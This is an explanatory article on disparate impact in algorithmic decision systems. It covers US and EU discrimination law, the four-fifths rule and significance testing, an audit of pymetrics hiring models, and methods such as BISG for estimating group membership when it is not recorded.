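# Disparate impact in algorithmic prediction systems: measurement, fairness criteria and ways to reduce it

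## What is disparate impact in a prediction system?

Disparate impact is a difference in outcomes between groups of people that results from a practice neutral on its face, meaning a rule, test or formula that applies to everyone alike and does not mention race, sex or any other group. The term comes from United States employment law, where it first described diploma requirements and aptitude tests. Lawyers and computer scientists now also apply it to statistical models, which do much of the sorting that such tests used to do. Disparity is a broader term for any measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause or justification. A disparity is disparate impact when a neutral practice produces it, but that does not by itself make it unlawful.

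### From data to decision

A prediction system allocates something people want, or want to avoid, based on a forecast about each person. A lender, for example, has records of past borrowers, and the facts in them (income, debts, missed payments) are the features. The lender chooses a target, the outcome the model should predict, such as repayment of the whole loan within three years. Each record also has a label, the recorded value of the target, which may be wrong if, say, a clerk misfiled a payment. A training program then looks for the formula that best reproduces the labels from the features. For a new applicant, the formula gives a score, perhaps 0.72, which the lender treats as an estimated chance of repayment.

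A score becomes a decision when it is compared with a threshold that someone has set. With the threshold at 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.72 gets the loan and one who scores 0.48 does not. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course, gives the usual notation: *x* for a person's features, *y* for the true outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), *ŷ* for the prediction and *a* for the person's group. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold, then *ŷ* = 1 whenever *s* is at least *t*. The features need not include *a*. People choose the target, the features and the threshold, and each choice can widen or narrow the gap between groups.

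Employers use such systems to screen applications, lenders to approve credit, and hospitals and insurers to decide who gets extra care. Judges consult risk scores when they set bail, welfare agencies flag claims for fraud checks, and tax authorities pick returns to audit. Some decisions are automatic, based on whether the score passes a threshold, while for others an official considers the score and then decides.

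*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 American enforcement actions over algorithms, in fields that include hiring, credit, housing, insurance and parole. In a California lawsuit described in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026), a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him. A class-action hearing in a suit against Workday is due in March 2027, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026). That suit tests whether a company that makes hiring tools can be liable for discrimination.

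### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group membership. Two of the cases that Chien and colleagues collected, both of which ended in settlements, show how it differs from disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ban on job discrimination, accused iTutor of using recruiting software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Such a rule explicitly uses age and sex. In Massachusetts, rental applicants alleged that SafeRent Solutions' tenant-screening program had a disparate impact on low-income Black and Hispanic applicants, including people with housing vouchers. A disparate impact claim can succeed even if the program does not use race as an input.

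Chien and colleagues point out that computer science papers tend to use "disparate treatment" to mean that a model uses group membership as an input, and "disparate impact" to mean unequal outcomes. Neither usage matches the law. Disparate treatment depends on intent, so an employer who adopts a postcode rule to keep out a racial group commits it even without recording anyone's race. Unequal outcomes are only the first step in proving a disparate impact claim.

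Intent is also why lawyers usually use disparate impact when a model makes the decision. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that it is hard to ascribe intent to an algorithm. They add that this is not quite settled, because some people think a model that takes group membership as an input calls for a disparate treatment analysis, and some have begun to wonder about "reasoning" models, which seem to state their intentions.

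### Griggs and the three-step test

The doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power ran a generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly confined its Black workers to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the four operating departments. It ended this policy when Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect on 2 July 1965. But employees now needed a high school diploma to leave the Labor Department, a condition the company had applied to the better departments since 1955. From 2 July, new recruits to those departments also had to pass two aptitude tests. From September, existing employees without a diploma could transfer by passing a test of general intelligence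 and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

The evidence showed a large disparity, but only indirectly. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. In a separate EEOC case, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two that Duke Power used. Neither pair of figures came from Duke Power's own applicants.

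The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, although their date looks suspicious. Chief Justice Burger, writing for all eight justices who took part, accepted that finding but still ruled against the company. He wrote that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer can keep such a practice only if it relates to job performance. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements met that condition. A vice-president testified that the company thought they would improve the workforce in general. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to perform well and win promotion.

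Burger did not condemn testing, but he wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract". One can demand the same of a hiring model that has learned the general traits of successful employees.

For two decades the doctrine rested on court decisions. In 1989, the Supreme Court's decision in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* made it harder to use by requiring plaintiffs to identify the specific practice behind a disparity and to persuade the court that the employer's business justification failed. Congress reversed the rule on justification in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII, but it kept the requirement to identify a practice. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel now argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's long-standing reading of these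 provisions is unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) notes that the opinion is not binding and does not stop private lawsuits.

The amended statute, available as the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), sets out a claim in three steps.

1. **A disparity with an identified cause.** The person who complains must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Statistics usually carry this step, and a federal rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, calls for scrutiny when one group's selection rate falls below 80 percent of the highest group's.
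2. **Business necessity.** The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. **A less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the person who complains can still win by pointing to another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The duty to identify a specific practice has an exception. If the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. A model that blends hundreds of features into a single score seems to fit this exception. To show business necessity, the defendant will often cite a number such as the model's accuracy, but accuracy measures how well predictions match labels. If a hiring model predicts supervisors' ratings very well, that is evidence of a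 link to the work itself only to the extent that the ratings reflect the work.

A claim can succeed without a less discriminatory alternative, because under the statute an employer loses if it cannot justify the practice. Duke Power lost this way, and no one had to design a better test. Cen and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement slightly when they write that a successful claim requires an alternative.

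A disparity alone is not unlawful. An employer whose test screens out more women than men may keep the test if it measures something the job needs and no equally good test does less harm. Title VII, as published by the EEOC, also does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment merely because their workforce does not match the makeup of the population. Business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination. Title VII covers only employment, but separate statutes apply similar legal tests in other fields, including housing.

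The European counterpart of disparate impact is called indirect discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which deals with racial and ethnic origin, distinguishes it from direct discrimination, the less favourable treatment of a person on grounds of origin. Indirect discrimination occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, in the wording that the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015) reproduces. A practice that has an objective justification falls outside the definition. This causes confusion because an American lawyer can speak of a lawful disparate impact, whereas in European law a justified disadvantage is not indirect discrimination.

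### A lender and two groups

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, using the same model and threshold for everyone. In group A, 600 applicants would repay a loan, compared with 400 in group B. The lender approves 600 people in group A, of whom 480 repay, and 400 people in group B, of whom 320 repay. Subtraction gives the remaining counts in each group's table.

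**Group A**

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 480 (true positives) | 120 (false positives) | 600 |
| Refused | 120 (false negatives) | 280 (true negatives) | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

**Group B**

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 320 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 400 |
| Refused | 80 (false negatives) | 520 (true negatives) | 600 |
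| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

A real lender could not fill in the "refused" rows, because a person who gets no loan has no chance to repay it. The example assumes we know which refused applicants would have repaid. Five rates can be calculated from the tables.

| Rate | In words | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Of all applicants, the share who would repay | 600/1,000 = 60% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
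| Selection rate | Of all applicants, the share who get the loan | 600/1,000 = 60% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| True positive rate | Of those who would repay, the share who get the loan | 480/600 = 80% | 320/400 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Of those who would default, the share who get the loan | 120/400 = 30% | 80/600 = 13.3% |
| Positive predictive value | Of those who get the loan, the share who repay | 480/600 = 80% | 320/400 = 80% |

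The disparity is in the selection rates. The impact ratio, which is group B's rate divided by group A's, is 40/60, or about 0.67. A creditworthy applicant has the same 80 percent chance of approval in either group, and an approved applicant is equally likely to repay. But applicants who would default are more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. Whether this benefits group A depends on how a default affects the borrower.

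The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse here because both are 80 percent. They match only because the lender approves exactly as many people in each group as would repay. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the lender approves, P(*ŷ* = 1 | *y* = 1). The positive predictive value is the share of approved people who repay, P(*y* = 1 | *ŷ* = 1). If the lender approved only 300 people in group B and 270 of them repaid, the true positive rate would fall to 67.5 percent and the positive predictive value would rise to 90 percent.

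A "positive" prediction means that the model predicts the outcome in question, whether that outcome is good or bad. In lending, the outcome is repayment, so a positive prediction favours the applicant, and a false positive is a person who gets a loan and defaults. In bail, the outcome is usually rearrest. Stanford MSE 125 uses the example of COMPAS, a risk score in use in Broward County, Florida, and counts a medium or high score as positive. A false positive is then a defendant who received such a score but was not rearrested, and this mistake can keep someone in jail. The selection rate, however, always measures how often people receive the favourable decision, which in bail is release.

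Which rates match between the groups also depends on which outcome the lender labels as positive. If the lender had built the model to predict default, each refusal would be a positive prediction. The false positive rate would then be the share of creditworthy applicants refused, which is 20 percent in both groups (120 of 600 in group A and 80 of 400 in group B). The true positive rate would be the share of future defaulters refused, which is 70 percent in group A and 86.7 percent in group B. Swapping the labels makes the false positive rates equal and the true positive rates unequal, the reverse of before, although every applicant receives the same decision.

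## How is a difference in selection rates measured?

The lender in the example approves 60 percent of applicants in group A and 40 percent in group B. Several formulas combine these two rates into a single measure of disparity, but different formulas can rank the same two disparities in different orders. A large disparity in a small sample may also be due to chance.

### Four measures

The impact ratio divides one selection rate by the other, and the rate difference subtracts one from the other. The odds ratio compares the odds of approval, meaning the number of people approved for each person refused. The odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5, in group A and 400 to 600, or 0.67, in group B. If *p*₁ is group A's selection rate and *p*₂ is group B's, the three measures are as follows.

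| Measure | Formula | Lending example | Value if the rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | *p*₂ / *p*₁ | 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 | 1 |
| Rate difference | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points | 0 |
| Odds ratio | [*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)] / [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] | 0.67 / 1.5 = 0.44 | 1 |

People often misread the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. If the impact ratio is 0.67 and the odds ratio is 0.44, an applicant in group B is 67 percent as likely as one in group A to get a loan, not 44 percent as likely. When the selection rates differ, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the impact ratio. The two are close when both rates are low.

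The rate difference measures what share of people a disparity affects. A lender that approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another has an impact ratio of 0.67, and so does a lender that approves 3 percent and 2 percent, but the gap is twenty applicants in a hundred at the first lender and one in a hundred at the second.

A fourth measure, the standardized mean difference, applies to scores before anyone sets a threshold. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If group A averaged 0.58 and group B 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.24 in each, the standardized mean difference would be 0.12/0.24, or 0.5. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) notes that this measure has precedent in lending.

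### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, the usual standard for judging the impact ratio, comes from California. In 1971 the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 professionals to advise it on job tests, and the guidelines it published in October 1972 were the first official document to contain the rule. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in August 1978, in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Supreme Court decided *Griggs* in 1971, before the rule was in print, although Chien and colleagues write that the Court endorsed the rule in that case.

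Under section 4D of the guidelines' current text (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which the guidelines define as a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* (1979), the agencies illustrated the rule with an employer that hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios relative to white applicants are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indian applicants indicates adverse impact.

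The agencies defended the 0.8 threshold as a practical, easily administered way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. They did not derive it from a theory of discrimination, and they denied that it permits 20 percent discrimination. They also allowed that a ratio above 0.8 could show adverse impact and that one below it might not. In one of their examples, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of white people nationwide. The pass rates are 90 and 96 percent, a ratio of 0.94, but the agencies would still find adverse impact because the national sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be excluded. In another example, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, the same as the lender's, but the agencies would not act on four hires without further evidence.

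American courts have questioned the 80 percent line as arbitrary since the 1980s, but computer scientists have been less wary of it. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how a rule of thumb for regulators became a definition in computer science. A 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" whenever the ratio is 0.8 or lower. This definition leaves out the employer's chance to justify the practice and the exceptions in section 4D. It would even cover the Hispanic applicants in the agencies' example, whose ratio is exactly 0.80.

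The definition then spread through software. Six of the seven fairness tools that Watkins and colleagues surveyed included a suggested threshold of 80 percent, and Aequitas, one of the six, also applied it to other measures, such as false positive rates. Microsoft's Fairlearn had no suggested threshold. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then used 0.8 from IBM's toolkit instead.

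Watkins and colleagues argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove disparate impact in court, where judges give more weight to significance tests. They also found no evidence that other areas of law had adopted the four-fifths rule. Chien and colleagues instead list the rule and significance tests together as the evidence courts typically rely on, but they agree that machine learning papers overemphasise the rule. The lender's ratio of 0.67 is therefore a reason to investigate further, but does not prove disparate impact by itself.

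Another objection is that the ratio ignores who was qualified. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, propose an index that subtracts each group's false negatives from its false positives, divides by the size of the group, and compares the results. The lender makes 120 errors of each kind in group A and 80 of each kind in group B, so the index is zero although the impact ratio is 0.67. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, the index cannot distinguish this lender from one who made no mistakes. Briscoe and Gebremedhin add that the impact ratio is undefined when an employer selects nobody, since the formula then divides zero by zero.

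### Size and statistical significance

Suppose an employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The impact ratio is 0.70, which appears to breach the four-fifths rule. If just one of those jobs had gone to a woman instead of a man, the counts would be 9 and 8 and the ratio would be 0.89, above the rule's threshold of 0.80.

The two-proportion *z*-test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the number of applicants in each group, and *p* for the selection rate of both groups together, the formula is:

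*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. For the 40 applicants, *p* is 17/40, or 0.425, and the standard error is 0.156. The observed gap is 0.15, so *z* is 0.96. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about a third of the time. This probability is the *p*-value. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when the *p*-value is below 5 percent, a threshold that corresponds to a *z* of about 1.96.

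Suppose a much larger employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women. The rates are 50 and 48 percent and the ratio is 0.96, but the standard error is only 0.007, so *z* is 2.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 200 times.

| Selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 and 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.83 |
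| 600 of 1,000 and 400 of 1,000 (the lender) | 0.67 | 8.94 |
| 6 of 10 and 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The last two rows have identical selection rates, but their numbers of applicants differ by a factor of 100. Their *z* values differ by a factor of 10, because *z* grows with the square root of the sample size. A high *z* therefore means that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a poor guide to whether the gap is large enough to matter.

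Sample size affects both significance tests and the four-fifths rule. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the impact ratio because, with thousands of applicants, even minor differences become statistically significant. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents discriminate, computes 34 impact ratios from a small set of invented profiles. One ratio, 0.774, is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but the paper warns that the rule ignores sampling error and so is easily triggered in samples of that size.

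A small sample can also hide a real disparity. If the first employer hires 10 of 20 men, *z* reaches 1.96 only if it hires 4 or fewer of 20 women, an impact ratio of 0.40 or less. The EEOC and the other agencies preferred a rule of thumb to a significance test because most employers don't hire enough people for the test to confirm even a large difference. When the numbers are small, the agencies look at a longer period, since a gap that recurs year after year is harder to attribute to chance.

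According to Chien and colleagues, courts generally want a disparity to be both statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) and practically significant (large enough to matter). Lending monitors apply the same two conditions. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) reports that approval rates for Black applicants to Upstart, an online lending platform, were lower than those for white applicants by a margin that met both. The monitor had not adjusted the rates for creditworthiness and did not treat the result as a violation. Under its method, the finding triggered a search for less discriminatory models.

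### Choices that change the answer

The impact ratio can give different impressions of the same decisions, depending on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Suppose a tenant-screening program accepts 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, well above 0.8. But the program refuses 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, a fivefold difference. The rate difference is 8 points either way, and the odds ratio is simply inverted, from 0.18 to 5.4. The choice of outcome matters in the agencies' arrest-record example because they judged practical significance by comparing exclusion rates.

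Papers on lending often compute the ratio for predicted default, which reverses its meaning. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), one model uses data from Lending Club, a loan platform, and predicts default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest quarter. Here, a ratio above 1 means the poorer group fares worse. The underlying rates matter too. In a second set of loans in the same paper, a fairness correction moved the ratio between partnerships and corporations from 0.65 to 1.04, close to parity. But it also raised the predicted default rate for every type of business from about 2 percent to between 16 and 19 percent, although only 5 percent of borrowers defaulted.

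Suppose scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and group A's average is half a standard deviation higher. The standardized mean difference is 0.5 wherever the lender sets the threshold, but the other measures change with the threshold.

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Rate difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 0.87 | 11.7 points | 0.40 |
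| 50% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 19.1 points | 0.45 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 | 6.3 points | 0.35 |

A selective employer is thus more likely to have an impact ratio below 0.8 than a lenient one that uses the same test on the same people. The difference in selection rates is smallest at the strictest threshold, where the impact ratio is lowest.

The ratio of selection rates depends on the reference group. The federal rule compares each group with the group with the highest selection rate, while the definition that Feldman and colleagues introduced compares a minority with the majority. If an employer selects 50 percent of the majority, 65 percent of a second group and 45 percent of a third, the third group's ratio is 0.69 under the federal rule and 0.90 under the Feldman definition. The majority's ratio is 0.77 under the federal rule.

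Someone must also decide who counts as a potential applicant. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women hired as firefighters in Brooklyn, who could be compared with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

**Intersecting groups.** The 1979 guidance does not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. Its stated reason is that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one against a subgroup. Such an impact is still possible. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of four groups and selects 70 white women, 70 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women. The selection rate is 50 percent for each sex and each race, but the subgroup rates are 30 and 70 percent, a ratio of 0.43.

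Pooling results across job types and age groups can hide differences in selection rates. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022 at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and then draw up shortlists for employers. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women's impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 0.786 for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, while it was slightly above 1 for part-time and low-paid jobs. Women aged 46 to 55 were shortlisted at a rate of 10.4 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for men of that age.

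Part of this contrast arises because the reassuring figure concerns hiring and the others concern shortlists. Galdón-Clavell also had no data on qualifications and could not separate the platform's effect from the staff's. But an assessment under the federal guidelines would usually have stopped at the reassuring figure, because it starts with the whole selection process for a job and normally covers the components only if the overall result shows adverse impact.

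An analyst who splits the data by job and tests 100 jobs in which both groups have the same chance of selection should expect about five significant results from luck alone at the 5 percent level. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of such false alarms. The analyst ranks the *p*-values of all *m* tests from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *k* at which the *p*-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and accepts the results up to that rank as significant. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the accepted results are then false alarms.

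### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools to one of the largest sets of real hiring decisions that outside researchers have obtained. The data came from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms, and covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to leave out confidential information but could not veto the paper.

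Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a position, pymetrics uses game records to train it to distinguish at least 50 people who already do the job from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, on average 58 percent of applicants. Each position attracts about 2,400 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues treat applicants who are not recommended as rejected, although they could not see what employers then did. Pymetrics tries to remove disparities from each model before employers use it.

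Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. Earlier research by pymetrics had reached the same conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues object that the federal guidelines concern selection for a particular job. If a vendor's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall selection rates for men and women could still be equal.

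They therefore tested each position separately, provided that at least 30 of its applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact against a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and *z*, calculated against the group with the highest selection rate, was at least 1.96. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Group | Recommended, all positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
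|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them, and 30.7 percent of all Black applicants applied to at least one. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The corresponding number for Asian applicants is 29,320.

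The share of applications is more than twice the share of positions partly because some positions attract far more applicants than others. A *z*-test also detects disparities more easily in positions with many applicants, so the count may miss small positions with equally low ratios. Grouping the positions by occupation again hides most of the disparities, leaving ratios below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering. Audits under New York City's law could hide disparities in the same way, because the law's official example of the calculation appears to merge data from different employers and positions.

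Adverse impact by sex was rare, affecting women in 1.8 percent of positions and men in 0.1 percent. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped applicants by both race and sex, 43.8 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. This is well above the 25.9 percent for Black applicants as a whole, but the test is also stricter, because each group is compared with the most selected group, whose rate tends to be higher when there are more groups.

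The main weakness is that about 60 percent of applicants have no recorded race, and Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer it. They expect their results to understate the number of people affected, since applicants with no recorded race are not counted and many positions had fewer than 30 people. That argument is sound, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't. Many applicants also live outside the United States, so the results apply an American standard to decisions that American law may not cover. The results do not establish a violation either, because the researchers could not measure how well the models predict job performance or whether less discriminatory ones were available.

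The study also found that 10 percent of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation. As a rough comparison, about 3 percent would receive no recommendation if the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 42 percent. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation, though this group had only about 500 people. Decisions by different employers may not be independent if they use the same vendor. Applicants could play the pymetrics games only once in 330 days, so every model that assessed them in that period used the same results.

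For a proper baseline, Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate to calculate how often independent decisions would reject someone from every position they applied for. The observed rate of total rejection was higher, however many applications people made. They ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American employers, and the independent baseline fitted well. That experiment is an imperfect control because it covered only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks from employers.

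The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But in a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions connected to their own by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

An impact ratio cannot detect whether every employer rejects the same people, because each employer could do so while selecting all groups at equal rates. The study does not establish whether these rejections were unfair. Models that all measured a real skill would also tend to reject the same people, and the study has no data on how well any of them would have done the job.

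## How can a disparity be measured when group membership is not recorded?

Calculating an impact ratio requires a count of the applicants in each group, which many organisations don't have. US lenders outside the mortgage market are the standard example. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race, but the regulation that implements it generally bars them from asking about race, as Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). (Mortgage lenders must collect and report applicants' race.) Yet when Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed practitioners at regulated lenders for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), almost all of them believed they had to test their models for discrimination.

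Many people don't answer even where asking is lawful. Most of the pymetrics applicants didn't answer, and only about 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation treats racial and ethnic origin as special category data, which an organisation may process only under an exception such as explicit consent. Sex is not a special category, so a European employer can usually compare men and women more easily than ethnic groups.

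### From a name and an address to a probability

Researchers and regulators fill the gap with proxies, meaning recorded features that carry information about group membership. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study racial disparities in care. It combines a person's surname *s* and place of residence *g* into a probability for each racial group *r*:

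P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

P(*r* | *s*), taken from a census table, is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the whole group that lives in that place. It is easy to confuse with the group's share of the local population.

Suppose a country has 200 million people in group A and 40 million in group B. An applicant has a surname shared by people of whom 40 percent are in group B, and lives in a census tract with 2,000 residents from group A and 1,200 from group B.

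| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the whole group living in the tract | 2,000/200 million = 0.001% | 1,200/40 million = 0.003% |
| Product | 0.0006% | 0.0012% |
| Product divided by the sum (0.0018%) | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The applicant probably belongs to group B, even though the group is a minority both among people with this surname (40 percent) and in this tract (37.5 percent). Group B makes up only a sixth of the country, so the surname and the tract are each evidence for membership, and together they raise the probability above a half. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, runs the calculation in the other order, starting with the makeup of the neighbourhood and updating it with the surname, which gives the same answer.

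The formula assumes that surname and address are independent within each group. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other. A variant called BIFSG adds first names and makes the same assumption about them.

According to *STRATA* (2025), the group BISG rates most likely is correct for about 85 percent of Florida voters, but the method misses 99 percent of people in the "Other" category. The census surname table leaves out surnames held by fewer than 100 people, so BISG can use only their address, as *ℓBISG* (2026) points out. More seriously, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) cites evidence that BISG's errors correlate with demographic and socioeconomic factors, which often also affect the decision under study.

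### Labels or weights

An analyst can assign each person to their most likely group and then compute selection rates. Some analysts also set a minimum probability, such as 80 percent, and drop everyone whose highest probability falls below it. Alternatively, an analyst can weight everyone by probability, so that the applicant above counts as two thirds of a person in group B and one third of a person in group A. If *b* is each person's probability of belonging to group B, and *y* is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, then group B's estimated approval rate is the sum of *b* × *y* divided by the sum of *b*.

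Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when each method goes wrong. They imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with 30 from group A and 70 from group B. Neighbourhood is the only proxy for group membership. In their most extreme case, a lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B, a gap of 40 points. Labelling puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood into group A and everyone in the poor one into group B, which gives a gap of 100 points. Each mislabelled person widens the gap, because the 30 people wrongly put in group A were all approved and the 30 wrongly put in group B were all rejected. Weighting gives the true gap of 40 points.

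Weighting measures the disparity correctly here only because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. In another of the paper's cases, the lender approves 70 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B in the poor one. The last row of this table swaps the two groups' rates within each neighbourhood.

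| Approval among neighbours | True gap | Gap with labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Group B favoured by 10 points | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Group A favoured by 10 points | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

Weighting divides a neighbourhood's approvals between the groups in proportion to their numbers. It therefore understates the gap if members of group A are approved more often than their neighbours from group B, and overstates it if they are approved less often.

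Labeling errors can also make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose the lender from the earlier sections mislabels 200 of the 1,000 applicants in each group, and the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. The approval rates of 60 and 40 percent would appear to be 56 and 44 percent, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.79, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold.

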